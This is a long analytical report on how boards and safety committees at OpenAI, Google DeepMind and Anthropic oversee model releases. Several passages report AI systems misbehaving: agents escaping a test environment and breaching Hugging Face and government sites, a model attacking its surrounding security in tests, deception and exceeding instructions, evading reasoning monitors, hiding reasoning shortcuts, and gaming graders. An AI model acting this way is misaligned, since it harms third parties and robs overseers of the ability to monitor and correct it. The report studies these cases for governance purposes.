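Suppose the Safety Advisory Group wants another month of work on a model and Altman wants to launch it now. Under the framework, Altman can accept the remaining risk and proceed unless the directors step in, so in practice the committee's power depends on hearing about the disagreement in time. The 2023 procedure handled this better because the board received the group's advice at the same time as management. A true approval right would also solve the problem.

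The framework's second version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and must disclose the adjustment publicly. The committee could still halt a release that met the relaxed requirements, since its power to do so does not depend on the framework's thresholds.

### Releases that OpenAI has held back

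In November 2025, Kolter said the committee's concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Fortune (2025) reported that his four-person committee could halt releases it found unsafe. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality.

OpenAI itself has announced several delays. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model indefinitely for more safety testing, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model the following month.

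A model called Astra presented a harder case in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but on August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

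In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It became the first model OpenAI rated Critical. By then, the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release and paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI concluded that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough and released the model on September 3, with limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

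The evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra's monitorability had fallen, meaning misbehavior was harder to catch by reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that models like Astra could evade this monitoring when instructed to.

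The committee's extra power seems most useful for problems like this one. Directors could decide that falling monitorability makes a release too dangerous even if the model has not crossed a threshold for cyberattacks. The Chinese report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (凤凰网, 2026) said that the committee had the final say on Astra. Neither of OpenAI's September posts mentions the committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether it questioned the release, attached conditions or accepted management's judgment.

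On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and would exceed its instructions without checking back. The previous week, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorization, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

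OpenAI's cancellation of a planned flagship model is strong evidence that it will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision, and news reports attribute the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. The committee may have approved or even demanded the cancellation, but OpenAI's public statements don't show that it did.

In a letter dated September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman when the committee had learned of the agents' breaches, what role it had in the investigation, and whether OpenAI had ever rejected one of the committee's recommendations (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He described the committee by its original mandate of advising the board, although it had gained the power to delay releases two years earlier.

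### An AI safety researcher joins the committee

On the day of Blumenthal's letter, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training models on people's judgments. He left OpenAI in 2021 to found an AI alignment research center. He and Kolter give the committee technical expertise that Meta's directors lack.

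In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and stressed that he was not endorsing the company's safety practices by doing so.

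He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by what outsiders can verify. The committee's work is hard to assess by that standard, because OpenAI does not routinely publish the committee's decisions, as Meta's Oversight Board does with its own. Some secrecy makes sense, because a published decision could reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards. But the committee could at least state which releases it has reviewed and whether it attached conditions.

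### The safety teams below the committee

The committee needs internal safety teams that will give it unwelcome news. OpenAI has often reorganized these teams. In May 2024 it dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. VentureBeat reported that the departures of the team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had fueled concerns about OpenAI's safety practices. The board founded the Safety and Security Committee later that month. In October OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI.

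In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left during a wider change of leadership, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company still had research leaders for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

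The two sides disagree more about how to describe the change than about the facts. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work and that nobody seemed to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. Constantin thought it mattered because no single team now saw all the risks together. Specialists may well judge each risk better this way, but a director who wanted to know how a model's risks combined would have to ask Jain, the executive responsible for the safety work under review.

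### The October 2026 firings

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had managed safety programs.

OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that the company also described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not disclose the specifics. The company did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face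 incident.

The researchers replied on October 8 in an open letter addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking a story about Astra's design to the press. They said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Each also gave a different account of what had gone wrong:

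- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation as it went along.
- **Wang** said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
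- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, checked with his managers, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

These accounts are more specific than OpenAI's, but they come from people defending themselves, and an employer may have legal reasons not to publish details about former staff. Wang confirms that she saw a sensitive email, but that does not show she did anything wrong. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it punished three people for safety work or disciplined them for real breaches.

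The firings could have a harmful effect on other employees either way. The researchers said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly, and they asked OpenAI to define how staff may work with outside safety organizations. Employees who don't know what is allowed may keep concerns to themselves, and the committee would then hear a more reassuring account of a model than OpenAI's staff believe. The committee could have investigated the firings or asked to hear from the three in private. It appears to have made no public statement on the matter.

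OpenAI did not use the researchers' dismissal to end its work with METR, as they had most feared it would. On November 16, the company began a program that places METR and three other outside groups inside OpenAI to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If these groups can report their findings directly to the Safety and Security Committee, its members will not have to rely as heavily on the executives whose decisions they review.

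## Google DeepMind's advisory boards and internal safety councils

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models for Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, but neither is its chief executive. Between 2014 and 2021, Google promised, negotiated or announced three forms of outside or separate oversight for its AI work, but none lasted. Internal committees now decide on releases.

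### How Page and Brin control Alphabet

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. In April 2026 Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Their voting shares make up only about 6% of Alphabet's shares across all three classes, though the founders may also own Class C shares.

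Google has had non-voting shares, which Meta now wants, since 2014. Alphabet pays its employees in these Class C shares, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells data on securities filings, points out that this pay never dilutes the founders' votes. Page and Brin would lose voting power if they sold their own Class B shares, as Zuckerberg would at Meta. They would lose their joint majority if they sold about 71 million Class B shares, less than a tenth of what they hold.

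All of Alphabet's directors face election every year, and shareholders can remove them without cause. The two founders can therefore replace the board if they agree. If Brin refused, Page would need the support of about 48% of the votes that neither founder holds.

A board veto over a model launch would be harder to overturn at Alphabet than at Meta, as long as at least one of Alphabet's founders was willing to let it stand. Meta's chief executive can replace directors who object to a launch. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has less than 1% of the votes. If the board blocked a Gemini release, he would need the support of both founders, or of one founder and many other shareholders, to change the board. The directors could dismiss him in the meantime.

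Both founders are still involved in the company, though. They are directors, and with Pichai they make up the board's Executive Committee, which handles certain high-level business matters but did not meet in 2025. Brin also returned in 2023 to work on Gemini. In February 2025, *The New York Times* reported that he had urged the Gemini team to work about 60 hours a week because the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks, had sped up. Directors who wanted to delay a Gemini model might have to persuade Brin, who is helping to build it.

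### The ethics board promised in 2014

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London research company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, required Google not to use their technology for military purposes and to create an ethics board to oversee its use of AI.

On paper, DeepMind's ethics board may have had powers well beyond approving releases. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give the board control of any AGI that DeepMind created. That power would begin only once AGI existed, and people still disagree about what would count as AGI. A source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders were on the board. Google never published the agreement or a list of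 members.

Later accounts describe a single meeting of the board, held in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, was a board member, and that December he helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. Google appears never to have explained what happened to the board.

Even if its terms were strong, the agreement was a private contract between Google and its own subsidiary, so no outsider could enforce it. Almost nobody knew who the members were, so few people would have noticed when they stopped meeting.

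### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders then tried to change who controlled the company's decisions. Talks with Google started around 2015, when Google reorganized under Alphabet, and went on for years. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that the founders wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In one version of the plan, Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind in return for rights to its technology.

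DeepMind's attempt to become independent would have changed the most of the three. An advisory board leaves the parent company in control of the laboratory's directors, but an independent DeepMind could have had directors whom Alphabet did not elect. Those directors might still have struggled to use their authority, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did in 2023.

DeepMind also depended on Google for money. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's corporate group waived £1.1 billion of its debt that year. Google had little reason to give up control of research it was paying for, and it refused. Hassabis told employees in April 2021 that the talks were over. According to the *Journal*, a review board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

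Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. Google DeepMind now makes the models behind Google's search engine, cloud services and apps, so separating it would cost Alphabet far more today than in 2021.

### The council that lasted nine days

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The council could only give nonbinding advice.

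More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from the council over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Critics also questioned the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. On April 4, before the members had met, Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

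The dispute was about who should advise Google, not about any advice the council had given. Google could end the council easily because, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, the council had no charter, funds or fixed terms of its own.

### Who approves a Gemini model

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes the company's current system. Some of the councils also appear on Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* web page. Alphabet's board committee has its own charter, *Risk and Compliance Committee*.

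| Body | Where it sits | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind | Approves model releases |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind | Reviews projects against Google's AI Principles |
| AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg | Google DeepMind | Works on extreme risks from future AGI systems |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Gives recommendations to the board and management |
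| Risk and Compliance Committee | Alphabet's board | Helps the board oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks |

Only the Launch Review forum has a stated power to approve models, and it is part of the organization that builds them. Its members presumably understand the models better than any outside director would, but they work for a company that wants to release them.

Of these bodies, the AGI Futures Council brings directors closest to AI safety. It discusses technical safety and security, the benefits of AGI, and support for ambitious science. But it advises on long-term questions, and its members include managers the board oversees, a flaw OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee shared in its first months, when CEO Sam Altman was a member.

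### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model without safeguards could add to the risk of severe harm. The highest threshold for AI research, for example, is the ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

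The process has several steps:

1. Staff test a model before its first external deployment, looking for signs that it is close to a threshold.
2. If it crosses an earlier warning line, called an alert threshold, they study the risk and write a response plan.
3. They add safeguards and assess the risk that remains. For a Critical Capability Level, they must also write a safety case.
4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether that risk is acceptable.

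The framework's short passage on governance does not identify this function. Version 2, from February 2025, gave three examples of bodies that could approve a response plan: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council, a group of executives. Google may have wanted the freedom to reorganize without rewriting the framework, but an outsider reading version 3.1 cannot tell who would be accountable for accepting a risk.

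That matters because the decision leaves a lot of room for judgment. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that it balances safety with innovation. When it judges the risk of misuse, it may conclude that releasing its own model adds little danger if a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected. It can also accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it thinks the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

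Unlike Meta's board plan, the framework also covers some internal use. In version 3.1 this means "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to automate AI research or build internal security systems.

### What Alphabet's board committees can do

Alphabet's board created the Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, after settling a lawsuit in which shareholders blamed directors for Google's antitrust troubles. Alphabet also agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. Bloomberg Law read the settlement as a sign that investors wanted to temper an aggressive competitive culture. AI safety was not the main reason for the committee.

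The committee's charter gives it good access to information. It can investigate any matter it considers important, see all of Alphabet's records and question any employee. It can also hire its own advisers at Alphabet's expense, and the managers responsible for risk can contact it directly at any time. A worrying test result from a Gemini model could reach the committee if one of those managers passed it on.

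The charter does not mention AI or give the committee power over releases. It also excludes any risk that the full board or another committee oversees directly. Alphabet says the full board oversees AI strategy and risk, while the new committee handles AI-related risks "as needed". The three members could reasonably disagree about whether a failed safety test was their responsibility. They may get clearer instructions now that the White House Accord of September 2026 addresses board committees.

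The Risk and Compliance Committee's members are Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, who also make up the Audit Committee. All three have held senior posts in finance. The board's most prominent scientists, John Hennessy (computer science) and Frances Arnold (chemical engineering), sit on the governance committee instead. The three members were already busy with the Audit Committee, which met thirteen times in 2025. The Risk and Compliance Committee met once in the last months of that year, and its charter requires at least four meetings annually.

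Alphabet's directors once had a more explicit duty to oversee some of AI's effects on people. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023) quoted an Audit Committee charter that covered "civil and human rights". According to shareholders who filed a proposal in 2026, Alphabet removed those words in October 2025, and the new committee's charter does not contain them. Alphabet replied that the full board remains responsible for the human rights risks of AI.

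### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that this apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at international AI summits. A Google executive explained that the model, which anyone could already use for free, was an "experimental" release, according to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development.

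Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally before releasing it. In April, it published a short model card, which Fortune reported an AI governance expert had criticized as "meager". More than six weeks after the launch, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) still said that the company would publish a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series was generally available.

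This episode shows that Google's launch process did not require a public report before release, and that a label was enough to delay the report. It does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous or that Google skipped its tests. Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google can skip the full capability assessment only for low-risk external deployments, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. A free model open to everyone would not qualify, whatever Google called it, but this rule covers testing a model, not publishing the results.

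### The end of the weapons pledge

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested Google's work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, the company published its AI Principles. The principles included a list of applications Google would not pursue, among them weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list on February 4, 2025, the same day it published version 2 of its safety framework.

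Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the change. They argued that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Some people would find this more responsible than refusing all weapons work, because democratic governments have to defend themselves. Still, when Hassabis sold DeepMind eleven years earlier, he had insisted on a ban on military use, which he now argued Google no longer needed.

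The change to the principles also affected every review that depends on them. Google's reviewers check launches against the principles, so a project that would have failed in 2024 could pass in 2026 even if the reviewers were just as strict. Google did not need anyone outside the company to agree to the change. There seems to be no public record of whether Alphabet's directors voted on it.

### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

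Google reported more promptly on its later models. When it launched Gemini 3 in 2025, it published a report on how it had tested the model against the framework's thresholds, according to its February progress report. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the newer model on September 30, 2026, and Kavukcuoglu announced on October 13 that everyone could use it. Google published an account of its safety work the same day and a full report that month.

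Under the procedure Google described in February, the Launch Review forum would have approved the release. That procedure did not require a vote by Alphabet's directors, and neither did the safety framework or the risk committee's charter.

The evidence included problems that directors might have wanted to discuss. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. More reassuringly, Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, although it occasionally tried to game its grading during training.

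Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outside groups. It found that AI was automating some parts of Google's AI research but had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole. This matters because a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds when its use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google can judge that partly from information about its own progress, which outsiders rarely see. Alphabet's directors have a right to see this information, so they are among the few people who could check the finding.

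### How shareholders voted on AI oversight

At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, SHARE, the Canadian group that had helped file a governance proposal at Meta in 2024, asked the board to add AI oversight to the Audit Committee's charter. The committee would have monitored Alphabet's AI policies and the risks to people's rights, and discussed important matters with the full board. SHARE did not ask for the committee to be able to approve or stop releases.

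The board opposed the proposal, arguing that the whole board should answer for a technology that affects every part of the business. That is a fair point, but this arrangement leaves no particular director responsible for asking to see safety evidence before a launch. The board also cited the expertise of its directors, including Page, Brin and Pichai. They understand AI, but an independent committee would be there to check them.

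*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimated how other shareholders voted by assuming that every Class B share followed the board's recommendations.

| Proposal in June 2026 | All votes in favor | Estimated support without Class B shares |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
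| Add AI oversight to the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The founders' votes defeated the proposal for equal voting, but they did not decide the one on board oversight, because nearly nine in ten of the other votes were also against it. Some investors may have thought that the new risk committee already provided this oversight, or that the Audit Committee was the wrong committee to provide it. Support for the data-use proposal barely changed from 2025, when it received 12.3% of all votes. As at Meta, most outside shareholders wanted more voting power, but far fewer backed the specific AI measures.

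## Anthropic's trust that elects directors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders gained a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes, but those votes fill only three of the seven board seats. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore cannot replace a board that blocks a release, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta.

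### How the trust works

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 by adding a new class of stock, Class T, to its certificate of incorporation. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, only the trust can hold this stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The original plan was for the trust to elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as the company passed certain dates and funding totals. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four.

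Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a goal rather than particular beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees neglect them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company can enforce the trust's terms in court, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. Members of the public cannot, although the trust exists for their benefit. No official oversees it as state attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit.

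The trustees choose directors and advise the board and executives. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's securities filing for the share sale, cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic must notify them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the certificate in force before the sale. The notice gives the trust time to act through its directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* report, said the trust could also block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. None of these accounts describes a veto over ordinary model releases.

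The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but Anthropic chose the first five. One of them was Paul Christiano, who left in 2024 for a government post and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. By late October 2026, one seat was empty and only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the original group. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

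### Who holds the votes since the share sale

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that described the company to investors, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
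| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' majority is new. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% however much stock Anthropic issues, so the founders do not face the dilution that worried Zuckerberg.

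Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders' shares amount to roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but they would keep their Class F votes after doing so.

No founder alone controls the votes of the Class F share. At least four of the seven founders must agree on how to cast them, or they are cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Even acting together, the founders can use the share to elect only the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

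Anthropic still counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. But if its board voted 4–3 to block a model, with the trust's directors in the majority, Amodei could not dismiss any of the four by written consent. He would have to persuade a director or the trustees, or use one of the routes around the trust described below.

### The directors the trust has elected

The trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, joined the board in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who had appointed him, but loops worked out that it must have been the trust because other shareholders had filled all the remaining seats.

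On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. The directors it had appointed then held four of the seven seats, a majority for the first time. That majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty in late October.

That left three directors elected by the trust and three others: Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the board's chair; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the certificate in force before the share sale, Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least five months, the trust's directors could not have stopped a release that the other three wanted.

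The trust could have ended this by filling the seat. Finding a good director takes time, particularly one without business ties to a company that deals with so much of the technology industry. Still, the trustees did not use their power to elect a majority of the board in the months when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and rewrite its voting structure.

### How the trust can lose an argument

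The new structure gives the trust less control over one of its four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes one of the trust's directors as "designated". If the trust elects someone to that seat, or removes its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

In a serious dispute, the employees could therefore decide whether the trust has a majority. If they rejected its candidate, it would have only three directors it had chosen. The employees might well side with the trust, since many joined because of the company's stated concern for safety. But they also own stock, and at OpenAI in 2023 nearly all the employees backed the chief executive against the board.

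Shareholders can also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic included these "failsafe" provisions when it created the trust, and the required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic explained that the trust was an experiment and might need correcting. The provisions are sensible because trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise pursue a bad policy indefinitely.

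Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected in 2024 that Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he argued that the company had not shown the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The objection still applied two years later. In the certificate, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

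The founders' new votes also matter here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, they could do this even if outside investors sided with the trustees. Amodei would start any such contest with an advantage because he is both a founder and the employees' boss, but he would still have to win over three other founders and much of the staff. This would be slower and far more public than signing a written consent.

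### What large investors can do

Before the share sale, investors who held voting preferred stock elected the director for Razavi's seat. An earlier version of the certificate required approval from either her or 61% of the directors for certain matters listed in a private agreement. Amazon and Google had no votes. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told *TIME* in 2024 that their shares also would not count toward a supermajority to change the trust.

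Their Class N shares remain nonvoting, and become Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer. But Anthropic also depends on these companies for financing and computing equipment. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering, and that Anthropic could still request another $10 billion in financing from Google, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance it, bought about $1 billion of stock.

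A supplier that disliked a long delay could offer worse terms on the next contract, even without a vote. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped defeat the board. Anthropic is less exposed to this kind of pressure than OpenAI was, because it has several large suppliers and estimated that it would keep about $117 billion from the offering and the accompanying private sale.

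### What directors may weigh

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's business. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission.

The law gives Anthropic's directors broad discretion. Under the Delaware Code, they meet their duty if they are informed and disinterested and make a choice that some person of sound judgment would approve. They owe the public no duty that would let an outsider sue. Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, but at a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on November 20, $2 million was about 22,500 shares, which many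 investors could afford.

This protects directors who delay a profitable model, as well as those who release one after deciding that the benefits outweigh the risks. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors could hardly refuse such a high price, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed other considerations. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought the test would come when the public benefit became costly. In his own article, *Berkeley Law professor* (2026), Gadinis argued that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". The law allows directors to put safety first, but someone must still bring them the evidence and give them a decision to make.

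### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Most of that machinery is in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework. Version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, set out how the company decided whether to release a model:

1. Staff tested the model and reported whether it had crossed a capability threshold. If it had, they also reported on whether the safeguards were strong enough.
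2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decided whether to proceed.
3. If they decided to deploy the model, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback on it to the board and the trust before going ahead.

The directors and trustees therefore saw the evidence before a launch, while Meta has not promised its directors the same. But the policy did not require them to respond, and the executives did not need their consent. The release decision belonged to Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Both are founders and are among the seven people who now share the Class F votes.

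The policy also gave the board some information about violations. Employees could report them anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer could go to directors instead. The officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases, so directors would not hear about a case the officer wrongly considered minor.

Anthropic's securities filing did not settle who now has final authority over releases. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who doubted that Meta's Oversight Board could serve as a model for AI, told Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. Sharma (*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, 2026) thought the filing did show who could pause a release, but advised investors to ask whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

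The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, the board approves them, and the trust must be consulted. Anthropic's board has therefore had the power to approve the safety criteria, one of the powers in Meta's plan, since the policy began in 2023.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

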